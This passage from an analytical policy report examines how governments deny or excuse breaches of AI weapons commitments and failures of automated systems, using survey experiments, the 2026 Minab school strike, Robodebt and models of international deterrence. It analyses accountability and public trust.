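| Pleading circumstances | No significant change | Fell | Fell by 0.28 | Restored 0.10 |

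The denial's effect of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the typical spread of people's answers, so the 0.28 for the plea of circumstances is about a third. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who read the plea would be less willing to punish than one who read "no comment" about 60% of the time. That effect is modest, but the one-sentence excuse had about 1.5 times the effect of the country's record of obeying the law, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that reputation will enforce AI commitments.

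The UN's reply removed only about a third of the benefit of pleading circumstances. The remaining benefit, 0.18, was slightly more than that of a denial that nobody had contradicted. Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or that people may change their minds more easily about facts than about morals.

A denial about an autonomous weapon could be harder to rebut than the denials in the experiment. The fictional UN experts there had physical evidence and eyewitnesses, but evidence of that kind did not settle the Kargu-2 case.

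Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment on 285 officials with foreign policy jobs. They messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users, mostly in foreign and defence ministries, and only 2% took part. More than half of the final sample were American. The officials reacted much like the public, although the effect of denials fell just short of statistical significance. Officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia responded strongly when a government blamed circumstances, while those from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria seemed to respond to denials instead. These differences were not statistically significant, so a government shouldn't rely on them when choosing how to answer an accusation.

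The scenarios did not involve AI, and the government in them never cited an accident, a faulty machine or an unfinished inquiry in its defence. Because "no comment" was the baseline, the experiment can't show whether saying nothing helps. Participants also judged a foreign government rather than their own.

In an experiment reported in *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) asked Americans about violations of rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. The government could accept the rule and apologise, distance itself from the violation, or attack the rule. Each response reduced the damage to the government's image without removing it, and different responses appealed to different kinds of voter. Morse and Pratt expected blame-shifting to make a government look more likely to obey the law in future but worse at its job. A minister who blames the software would face the same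 trade-off, since he would be telling voters that his ministry had deployed software that didn't work.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and telephoned parents to collect their children. Some pupils were still waiting when the school was hit, the Associated Press reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In an investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg reported that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds.

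Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media reported 168, and Iranian officials have since said more than 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months searching open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168. This is probably the best estimate available, because Airwars is independent of both governments and has names to support its count.

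The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility.

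Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the administration wanted an overwhelming first day and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. They said staff fed the old classification and other possible targets into Maven, which the American company Palantir makes. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, expected Maven to flag stale information, though the officials did not know why.

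Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut civilian harm prevention teams by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the error.

Early reports blamed old data and played down AI. On 11 March, The New York Times quoted officials who thought the error was probably due to "human error in wartime" rather than new technology, as Klare recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. These accounts are compatible, because the data were wrong before Maven received them and people then relied on Maven to detect the error.

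None of this shows that an AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes clear. Maven is a decision-support system, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans made the final decision about what to attack. If they did, the strike would not have broken a promise to keep people in control, however poorly they checked the target. Because no breach by an autonomous weapon has been proven, Minab only tests what happens when people suspect that AI contributed to a massacre.

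The strike may well have broken other rules. On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources describe an old database entry. Both could be true, but a commander's supposed presence would suggest that somebody had looked at this target recently.

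### What the administration said

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. On 5 March, five days after the strike, Reuters reported that a first internal review had found American forces likely responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. President Donald Trump still denied or doubted American responsibility for months, and at one point suggested that Iran had carried out the strike.

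In June he used two incompatible defences. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, he told reporters that "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", which sounds like an admission of an accident. But on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us", and added that missiles had been flying all over the place. On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

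Trump was claiming that the facts were unknowable, which is easier to maintain than a flat denial because no single piece of evidence refutes it. Iran's government helped him by shutting down the internet on the first day of the war, keeping most foreign journalists out and using the dead children in its propaganda. This gave Americans who wanted to distrust the accusation some reason to do so. His claim lasted even though investigators had a known type of missile, years of satellite images and American officials who were willing to talk. An army accused of leaving a drone in autonomous mode would face far less evidence.

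Cooper's response was closer to an excuse based on circumstances. He told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The Associated Press also places the school inside the base's outer walls, but the UN mission found the school clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use.

When the UN mission published its findings, the administration attacked the institution behind them. A White House spokesperson said the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Morse and Pratt's survey suggests that such attacks achieve little. Reminding some participants that critics had accused the UN of bias did not significantly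 weaken the UN's replies, although the sample might have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The administration's most consistent defence has been delay. The full investigation began in March, and officials say it has been all but complete for months. Hegseth said in the summer that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In July, CNN reported that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the investigation report would not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to another Bloomberg story, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. By contrast,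 it had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike within a month.

The elections have now passed, and on 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item that draws on The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not given the cause of the strike. It also described a wider lack of information, reporting that in March the Pentagon stopped helping members of Congress visit the region unless Hegseth personally approved, and that his press conferences with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ended in early May.

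### The political price

Members of Congress have asked questions from the start, but the administration has not released its report in response to their letters. In March, 46 Democratic senators demanded a swift investigation, and 120 House Democrats asked whether the United States was responsible and what part AI, including Maven, had played, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. More than two dozen senators wrote again in July and gave the administration a week to release its findings. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent another letter about Minab and other civilian deaths in the war.

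A few Republicans joined the criticism. Senator John Kennedy apologised for the strike in March and called it "a terrible, terrible mistake". Senator Mike Rounds said in the summer that Congress had not received enough information. Thomas Massie went furthest, introducing a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth. One article linked the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection, which made the argument about human choices part of a process that could, in principle, remove him from office.

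The draft defence bills might force the Pentagon to hand over the final report, but the House committee's version sets the deadline at 30 days after the report is completed. The Pentagon could delay the start of those 30 days by describing the investigation as ongoing for months after finishing most of it. A fixed calendar date would be much harder to evade.

Voters punished the president's party. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, and KSL's *US military carries out targeted strikes on Iran* attributes this partly to dissatisfaction with how Trump had run the war and to high fuel prices. Some voters may also have been reacting to the deaths of children at the school, but a war that raised petrol prices would have been unpopular without them. We can't tell from the election result how much the deaths mattered, or whether anyone voted against the use of AI.

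The delay may still be a mistake. It kept the findings from voters on 3 November, but from January the administration's opponents will control the committees that can summon witnesses and demand documents. If the report is as damaging as Bloomberg's sources suggest, a hostile Congress could give it more attention than it would have received in July. For now, the clearest consequence is nine months of suspicion and bad publicity, which is very little for what Bloomberg describes as the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

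### Whether blaming AI hides human choices

In April, people were speculating that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, might be partly to blame. Commanders could use a version of it through Maven. Crootof wrote that month that blaming the technology would be a mistake. She blamed the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and the leaders who had scrapped the policies and posts meant to prevent such errors.

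The information that has come out since mostly supports her. People chose the timetable, cut the review teams and left the analyst's note where nobody choosing targets would see it. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A company in that position would say so whether or not it was true, but two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government does have primary responsibility for the data.

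Crootof's argument is weaker as an account of causes. Maven allowed staff to process targets at a speed that left little time for doubt, and some of them trusted it to do a job it wasn't doing. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. If it works as described, it might have caught the error about the school had it been in place before the strike. An inquiry limited to ministers and officers could miss this weakness, which might then remain in other armies' software. Crootof would probably not object, since her point is about who should answer for the strike, and she also warns that AI can spread bad data faster and that people defer to machines.

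In this case the administration has not publicly blamed AI. It had made Maven central to its way of fighting, so blaming defective AI would have reflected badly on its own decisions. The headlines emphasised AI more. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* attributes the strikes to AI in its title, although the article also lists the rushed schedule, the old data and the staff cuts. Critics of military AI understandably emphasise the software, but this can draw attention away from the minister who cut the reviewers.

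Blaming "human error" can hide as much as blaming a machine. An analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier and written them down, but the phrase suggests that a tired analyst forgot to update a map. People much higher up made the decisions that left the note useless and removed the staff who might have asked about the building. A government can protect its leaders as easily by blaming a junior officer as by blaming a machine, and if it blames the officer, it won't have to explain why it bought the machine.

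## What failures of automated systems do to trust in government

A minister who blames a junior officer for a bad strike may keep his job and his poll ratings. But people who recognize the excuse as false may believe the next official statement a little less, even if it comes from a minister who had nothing to do with the strike. A government can therefore lose trust without any leader losing an election, and this loss could be a further penalty for breaking a promise about AI.

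### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Approval is how people judge a particular leader, and it matters much less once he has left office. Trust is a belief about the government as a whole, for example that the tax office calculates correctly or that the defence ministry tells the truth, and it carries over to the next government. One can change without the other. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over a scandal about childcare benefits, but two months later the party of its prime minister, Mark Rutte, again won the most seats in parliament. Many voters evidently still preferred him to his rivals, but they may not have trusted what the tax authority told them.

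Citizens can trust a government's competence, honesty or goodwill (that it acts in their interest) without trusting all three. For example, someone might think the army is skilful and well-meaning but expect it to lie about its mistakes.

*Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar list from the sociologist Claus Offe. In his view, institutions maintain trust by telling the truth, keeping promises, treating people justly and showing solidarity with the disadvantaged. The first two correspond roughly to honesty and the others to goodwill. The list doesn't include competence, although an accident probably damages trust in an institution's competence first.

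Suppose a government has promised that a person will approve every strike, and a faulty drone attacks without approval. If officials admit this at once, people should mainly doubt their competence. One fault may not worry them much, but a second drone with the same fault would suggest that nobody had fixed it.

If officials hide the fault and a newspaper finds out, people will doubt their honesty too. A citizen who learns that the ministry lied about one drone has reason to reconsider what it said about others. She may also doubt its goodwill if hiding the fault left people in danger.

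A deliberate breach, such as ordering crews to switch off the approval step, need not make the government look incompetent and may even win a battle, but it does show that the government's word was unreliable. The effect on goodwill depends on who benefits, because citizens may think a government that broke a promise to foreigners to protect its own soldiers was on their side. The clearest breach of a commitment could therefore do less harm to trust at home than a badly handled accident. These predictions follow from the definitions, and the available experiments test only parts of them.

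### AI in the tax office, the benefits office and the court

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how learning about automated administration affects trust. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and surveyed 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions of how the state might work, one about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail decisions. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

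- People do the work, slowly and with some mistakes.
- AI does much of it, faster and more consistently.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state has lost the staff and expertise to manage without it (dependency).
- AI brings the same benefits, but citizens can hardly challenge its decisions (contestability).
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can find out how it decides (assessability).

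Participants then rated two statements about trust from 1 to 7: that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests, and that it makes quick and good decisions. These cover goodwill and competence, but not honesty. Two more statements measured whether people felt they were losing control over government decisions. The table gives the average ratings for the human version and how much each other version differed from it.

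| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Benefits, but dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Benefits, but no real way to challenge | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| Benefits, but nobody can assess it | −0.55 | +1.29 |

Efficient AI raised trust but made people feel less in control. When participants also read about one of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the human version, and their sense of control fell much further. Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until citizens notice what they have given up.

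A citizen who already has the faster service starts from the higher level of trust, so the better comparison for her is between the version with only benefits and the versions with a problem. That difference is about one point, twice what the efficiency had added.

Welfare was a partial exception. Only the AI that nobody could assess lowered trust significantly compared with the human version (by 0.40). The falls of 0.24 and 0.20 for the other two problems could be due to chance. This may be because the human version described waits of four to six weeks and hardship for people in urgent need. Trust started lower in welfare than in the other two areas, and efficient AI raised it more, by 0.67.

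The version about challenging tax decisions is especially relevant to promises of human control. It describes a system in which an official must sign every tax assessment, but after staff cuts most officials approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them. Trust fell by 0.57. Superficial human control might reduce the blame a government receives after one accident, as the studies of car crashes suggest, but also reduce trust in the government once people learn that approval had become routine. The tax text also described a slow and expensive appeals process, so the missing review may not explain the whole fall.

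A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no version in which human officials were equally unaccountable. A benefits office run by people who gave no reasons and ignored appeals might have lost just as much trust. The results show that news of bad automated administration lowers trust, but not that it does so more than news of equally bad human administration. Participants also answered straight after reading about an imaginary system, and the effect might fade within weeks.

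### When the armed forces ignore the Prime Minister

A Japanese experiment offers a closer parallel to a weapon that acts outside its orders. Kato, Oshida and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Values or a Democratic Value?*, asked 901 people in January 2025 to imagine that Japan's Self-Defense Forces were carrying supplies for an American operation in Africa. In the scenario, enemy fighters threw explosives into the Japanese post, and the Prime Minister ordered the mission to continue. Some participants read that the forces obeyed, and others that the commanding officer thought the risk too high and stopped the mission on his own authority. Half of each group also read that the explosion had killed two Japanese soldiers.

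The officer's disobedience lowered trust in the Prime Minister by 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, from an average of about 3. The fall was almost the same whether or not anyone had died. Average trust in the armed forces fell by only 0.18, just short of statistical significance, but the effect differed by political views. Strong conservatives trusted the forces about a point less after the disobedience, while strong liberals trusted them about 0.9 points more in the version with deaths.

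Kato and colleagues conclude that people judged the officer mostly by whether they liked what he did, and less by the principle that soldiers should obey elected leaders. The Prime Minister lost trust, mainly among moderates and conservatives, even though he had given a clear order and the officer had ignored it.

The same reaction could follow when a machine ignores an order. A head of government who says "I told it not to" is admitting that he doesn't control his own forces. He may find it harder to blame a drone than an officer, since the government chose and tested the drone and can't satisfy anyone by dismissing it for insubordination.

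Other parts of the result are less likely to carry over to drones. The officer's professional judgement that the mission was too dangerous may have convinced some participants that the order was a bad one. Some of the 0.47 may therefore reflect doubts about the Prime Minister's policy, which a software fault in a drone would not raise. Any effect that came from liberals admiring the officer's courage is also unlikely to appear with a drone.

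It also matters whether the disobedience stops military action or starts it. The officer stopped a mission, whereas the feared failure of an autonomous weapon is an attack that nobody ordered. An earlier Japanese experiment by Sou Shinomoto included an officer who joined a battle on his own initiative. Trust in the armed forces fell, but Shinomoto did not measure trust in the Prime Minister. A drone that attacked without orders might reduce trust in a leader by more than 0.47 because people could die, or by less because people know that machines break. Trust in a Prime Minister is also closer to approval of a leader than to trust in the whole government, so the damage might end when he leaves office.

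### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two real failures of automated administration were far larger than anything in these experiments. In 2015 Australia introduced a system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare. It compared people's benefit records with their income tax returns and issued debts automatically. The system assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would assume she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income while on benefits.

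*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that one scheme issued wrongful debts to about 470,000 people. The scheme lasted until 2020 despite early warnings. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to detect the risk of fraud in childcare benefits. Between 2012 and 2018, the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The algorithm disproportionately singled out people from ethnic minorities who held a second nationality.

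Both affairs involved more than accidental error. Robodebt's arithmetic was incompetent, but a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, also found that officials had been dishonest when questioned about the scheme's legality. Flew's *The other cost of Robodebt* recounts, from the commission's report, how the responsible minister's office used friendly media to spread a story about welfare cheats, with people who complained among the targets. Someone who received a false debt and then saw the government attack other victims in the press had reason to doubt its competence, honesty and goodwill. In the Dutch case, the treatment of minorities probably damaged trust in the government's goodwill most.

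The Commission wrote that Robodebt "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system". The commissioner had heard a great deal of evidence and the judgement is very plausible, but it doesn't specify how far trust fell or for how long. Flew, a professor of communication in Sydney, adds that the scheme damaged trust in AI and in the media, particularly among people who depend on welfare, but he gives no survey figures either. Parviainen and colleagues write that such scandals "can generate deep distrust", which is a claim about what is possible. The British experiment measured a loss of about half a point on a seven-point scale, but the system was imaginary.

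A comparison of national surveys from before and after either affair would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic was also changing what people thought of their governments when Australia ended Robodebt in 2020 and the Dutch cabinet resigned in early 2021. A better study would follow people who received a false debt and similar people who did not, though it could still miss the effect on people who only read about the affair in the news.

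Automation may also matter less than it seems to. Robodebt applied a simple rule that officials had chosen and used no machine learning. Bouwmeester compares the Dutch affair with a similar injustice in Norway that was not caused by an algorithm. The Norwegian welfare agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments, and 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud, because national law conflicted with European rules.

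Both governments wronged their own residents under domestic law, whereas breaching a commitment on autonomous weapons would break a promise to other states, and the victims would usually be foreigners. Hundreds of thousands of Australians could tell from letters they received that the government had made a mistake, but hardly any Americans have personal experience of the Minab school strike. A failure abroad should therefore do much less damage to citizens' belief that the government acts in *their* interest. The two kinds of failure are most alike when the government is dishonest about them, because a government that misleads the public about a foreign strike is lying to its own citizens.

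### When there is little trust to lose

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 Ipsos survey that asked people in 30 countries, not including China or Russia, whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did. Singapore came first with 81%, and the United States came last with 31%, just below Japan with 32%. Australia had 46% and the Netherlands 48%. Britain and Canada scored lower than both, so the Australian and Dutch figures do not show that Robodebt or the benefits affair reduced trust.

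The American figure depends on the question. When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% did and 47% did not. On either measure, trust is not high in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so a broken promise would have less of it to destroy.

Some arithmetic shows how much this might matter. Let *q* be a citizen's confidence that her government is trustworthy, and suppose she thinks an untrustworthy government is four times as likely to break a promise about AI as a trustworthy one. If she learns of a breach, her confidence should fall to

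*q* / (*q* + 4(1 − *q*)).

The first three rows use the survey percentages as starting points, although the percentage of people who trust a government isn't the same as one person's confidence.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 10% | 21 |
| 54% | 23% | 31 |
| 81% | 52% | 29 |
| 95% | 83% | 12 |

The distrustful citizen at 31% and the very trusting one at 95%, who gives the government the benefit of the doubt, both lose fewer points than the citizen in the middle. A broken promise reduces trust most among people who were leaning towards believing it.

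The factor of four is invented and could be much lower. Someone who thinks every government would break such a promise learns nothing about her own government when it does, so her confidence in it doesn't change.

Many people seem to expect little from government use of AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a 2025 survey about six things that government agencies might achieve with AI. The largest group, 35% of respondents, was not confident about any of them. More were confident of better services (43%) than of transparency (34%) or fair treatment (35%). Only 37% were confident that people would keep the final say in critical areas, and 36% were not. These questions concerned civilian agencies, so confidence in human control of secret weapons could be quite different.

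The survey also complicates the idea that distrust protects a government. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but the OECD did not find the same pattern between countries. In Norway, where trust in government is generally high, more than 40% of people were not confident about any of the six outcomes. A failure there might confirm people's doubts about AI and still damage their trust in the state.

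Low trust can nevertheless reinforce itself. If citizens expect a government to break its promises, a breach does it little harm, so it has less reason to keep the next one. Each breach then confirms their expectation. Parviainen and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin, who regards distrust as the proper attitude towards a government that performs badly. He may be right about what citizens should believe, but even justified distrust weakens the threat of losing their trust.

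People who distrust a government's AI may oppose its use, even if their general trust in government doesn't fall. In the British experiment, between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the government to use less AI after reading about one of the three problems. Researchers cited by Parviainen and colleagues counted more than 60 cases in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America in which public bodies cancelled or paused automated decision-making projects. A minister who cares about a programme might fear losing it more than a fall in general trust. This threat is weaker for weapons, because the public doesn't have to use them and armies can keep much of their development secret.

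### Whether a prompt admission would help

Nobody knows how Australians would have reacted to an early admission of failure over Robodebt, so the case can't show whether one would have saved some trust. Australia's disclosure of the Medicare breach can't show this either, because the failure was mostly a company's. The closest experimental evidence is Morse and Pratt's 2022 study, in which an apology limited the damage to a government's image, but so did the other responses. The study doesn't settle whether the speed of a response matters.

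In theory, an admission should protect belief in a government's honesty at some cost to belief in its competence, because it removes any doubt that the failure happened. Let *c* be the trust a government loses because of the failure itself, *h* the further trust it loses if people discover that it hid the failure, and *e* the probability that evidence emerges. Admitting the failure costs *c*. Hiding it costs *e* × (*c* + *h*) on average, so hiding is cheaper when

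*e* < *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If discovery would damage trust twice as much as an admission, the government does better to hide the failure whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. With the 0.2 chance used earlier for a weapon that leaves little evidence, discovery would have to do five times as much damage as an admission before hiding and admitting were equally bad. So even if prompt admission limits the loss after exposure, a government whose army holds the only log may still say nothing. Records that the army can't secretly alter would change the calculation only if outsiders had some chance of seeing them.

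An experiment could measure *c* and *h* directly. Three groups would read about the same faulty drone. The first would read that the government disclosed the fault the next day, the second that it confirmed the fault only after a newspaper report, and the third that it denied the fault until investigators proved otherwise. Participants would then rate the government's competence, honesty and goodwill separately. If people punish the fault and ignore the cover-up, the first and third groups should give similar ratings.

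Even good estimates of *c* and *h* would measure the damage to the government as an institution, and a minister may have left office before that damage occurs. The coalition that introduced Robodebt in 2015 had been out of power for more than a year when the Royal Commission reported. A minister who hides a drone's failure can likewise keep public approval now and leave the loss of trust to whoever is in office when the truth comes out.

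## What other governments can do to a violator

Even if a government survives criticism at home for breaking a commitment, other governments can refuse to share technology with it, impose sanctions or drop their own promises. The lawyer and economist Andrew Guzman developed a well-known theory of how such pressure leads states to keep their commitments. In *How International Law Works* (2008), he assumed that states are selfish and have no particular respect for law, and argued that they would still often comply.

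### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Thompson, a political scientist at Ohio State University, summarises the three forces in Guzman's theory:

- Reciprocity: a state fears that others will stop cooperating if it does.
- Retaliation: it fears that others will punish it.
- Reputation: it needs to look trustworthy in order to find partners later.

Suppose a state promises that a person will approve every strike, then secretly drops this step, and a rival finds out. The rival could drop its own approval step (reciprocity), stop selling the violator computer chips (retaliation), or refuse to sign the next agreement with it (reputation). Retaliation usually hurts the punisher too, and in this case the rival would lose the income from the chips.

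Reciprocity and retaliation work best between two states. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), an international law blog post, notes that neither is very effective in treaties with many members, a point Guzman accepts. If one party to a ban on autonomous weapons cheats and another responds by building them, the second also breaks its promise to every state that complied. Sanctions are expensive for whoever imposes them but benefit all the members, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act. Some breaches can't lawfully be reciprocated. For example, a party to the First Additional Protocol whose civilians have been bombed may not bomb civilians in return.

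Promises that dozens of states have made therefore depend mainly on reputation for enforcement. According to the blog post, even reputation probably does little to enforce some treaties, such as the one that set up the International Criminal Court. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, accept that reputation matters between pairs of states but are sceptical that it does in larger groups.

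### How likely punishment has to be

The earlier formula for deterrence treated the cost of punishment as a single number. When other states do the punishing, we can break that number down. Suppose cooperation is worth *b* to a state each year (*b* no longer stands for the chance of blame), and that a state caught cheating loses it for *T* years. Governments care less about benefits the further away they are, so each year of waiting multiplies the benefit by *δ*, a number below 1. The total loss is

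*L* = *b*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

Let *g* be the gain from a breach, and *q* the chance that others detect it, tie it to the state and judge the state culpable. A selfish state keeps its promise if

*g* ≤ *qL*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 10, *b* is 4, *δ* is 0.9 and the exclusion lasts five years. Then *L* is about 14.7, so *q* must be at least 0.68 to deter cheating. Suppose also that other governments have a 90% chance of detecting the breach, a 90% chance of tying a detected breach to the government responsible, and a 70% chance of then judging that government culpable. Each probability is fairly high, but multiplied together they give a *q* of only 0.57, which is below 0.68, so the government cheats.

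Other states could exclude violators for longer. With *q* at 0.57, seven years would be enough to deter a breach. But long exclusions are hard to keep up, because the states that impose them also lose the benefits of cooperating. Even permanent exclusion, a loss of 36 in this example, deters a breach only if *q* is at least 0.28. If the chance of detection is 20%, as it might be for a drone's hidden software setting, *q* falls to about 0.13, which is too low for permanent exclusion to work.

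Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence here too. If other states wrongly punish careful states 10% of the time, *q* has to reach 0.78. This calculation holds *L* fixed, which makes deterrence look easier than it is. A state that expects to be punished occasionally whatever it does gains less from cooperation, so it has less to lose by cheating.

### When the breach might have been an accident

Careful states will also have accidents with autonomous systems, and this makes it harder for others to learn from an incident. Suppose half of all states are cheats and half are careful, and that in a given year a cheat has a 60% chance of a visible incident and a careful state a 10% chance. After one incident, the probability that the state is a cheat is

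0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

If careful states have incidents 30% of the time, perhaps because the technology is new, the probability that a state with an incident cheated falls to 67%. These numbers are also illustrative. Other governments could punish every state that has an incident, but about a third of those states would be innocent. They could instead wait until they are 80% sure, but then a cheat could escape punishment for its first incident.

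A second incident in another year would raise the 67% to 80% if the two incidents were independent. But drones of the same type share software faults, so the incidents may not be independent. Other states might therefore reasonably judge a government more by its repairs than by the number of its accidents.

States also have options between ignoring an incident and punishing it. In a RAND paper on verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest several for ambiguous findings. A government that suspects a violation could first request clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. It could then investigate a particular site or group of employees, ask for more intrusive access, or in an extreme case demand that the suspect turn off its AI chips during the investigation. It could also impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability.

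Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from committing one large violation as a series of small, deniable ones. Suppose a state divides the earlier breach into five parts, each worth 2 and each with a 70% chance of leaving suspicious but inconclusive evidence. If other governments ignore such evidence, the state gains the full 10 without penalty. If it loses a fifth of *L*, about 2.9, for each suspicious finding, the expected penalty for each part is just over 2, so cheating leaves it slightly worse off. But a careful state that has a suspicious accident in 30% of years would also lose about 0.9 a year on average. That is nearly a quarter of what cooperation is worth to it, so some honest governments might prefer not to join.

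### Reputations that don't spread or last

The example so far assumes that a violator loses all of its cooperation with other states. The political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones doubt this. They argue that a state has several reputations, so a state that breaks arms control agreements may still be a trusted trading partner. If only a quarter of the cooperation in the example depends on keeping promises about AI, *L* falls to 3.7, and the state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

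A violator's reputation probably suffers more widely if other governments think it lied than if they think its engineers wrote bad software. A government that lied about its drones might also lie about its missiles. Bad software gives others a reason to avoid that government's software, but little reason to doubt its word on unrelated commitments such as fishing quotas. A violator that can present its breach as an accident may therefore limit the damage to one area.

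Rachel Brewster, an international lawyer, makes a different objection. The reputation belongs to the state, but governments make the decisions, and they may leave office before the state suffers the consequences. A leader who expects to leave in two years and doesn't care what happens afterwards would count only the first two years of the five-year exclusion. That loss is worth about 6.8, less than the gain of 10. Other states may also judge a new government afresh and end the exclusion early.

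After changes of government, the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, soon rejoined, and four years later gave notice again (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Rejoining took thirty days and needed nobody's permission. This suggests that states want large members back quickly, although withdrawing was lawful, so it isn't a case of unpunished cheating. AI agreements would need the United States and China even more than climate agreements do.

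### Whether foreign publics would support a penalty

Democratic governments are more likely to punish a foreign violator if their own voters want them to. A 2019 survey experiment tested this with 6,258 people in the United States, Britain and France. Participants read about a war between a foreign government and an armed opposition group. For each side, they read reports that its forces had been either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, with no other difference in wording.

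Participants then said whether they approved of how each side was fighting and what their own country should do. The table shows the average answers about the foreign government, first when it violated the law and then when it complied. On the scale for speeches, 1 means strong support for condemning the government, 4 for saying nothing and 7 for praising it. On the economic scale, 1 means sanctions, 4 means doing nothing and 7 means aid.

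| Country | Approval (0 to 1) | Speech (1 to 7) | Economic policy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 → 0.57 | 3.6 → 4.1 | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Britain | 0.38 → 0.56 | 3.5 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.0 |
| France | 0.43 → 0.52 | 3.7 → 3.9 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Obeying the law clearly helped a government's image. Answers to further questions suggested that this was partly because people thought obedience improved its reputation in the world and partly because they thought it was morally right. Support for sending troops was low throughout. In Britain, for example, 12% would have sent them to help a government that broke the law and 16% to help one that obeyed it.

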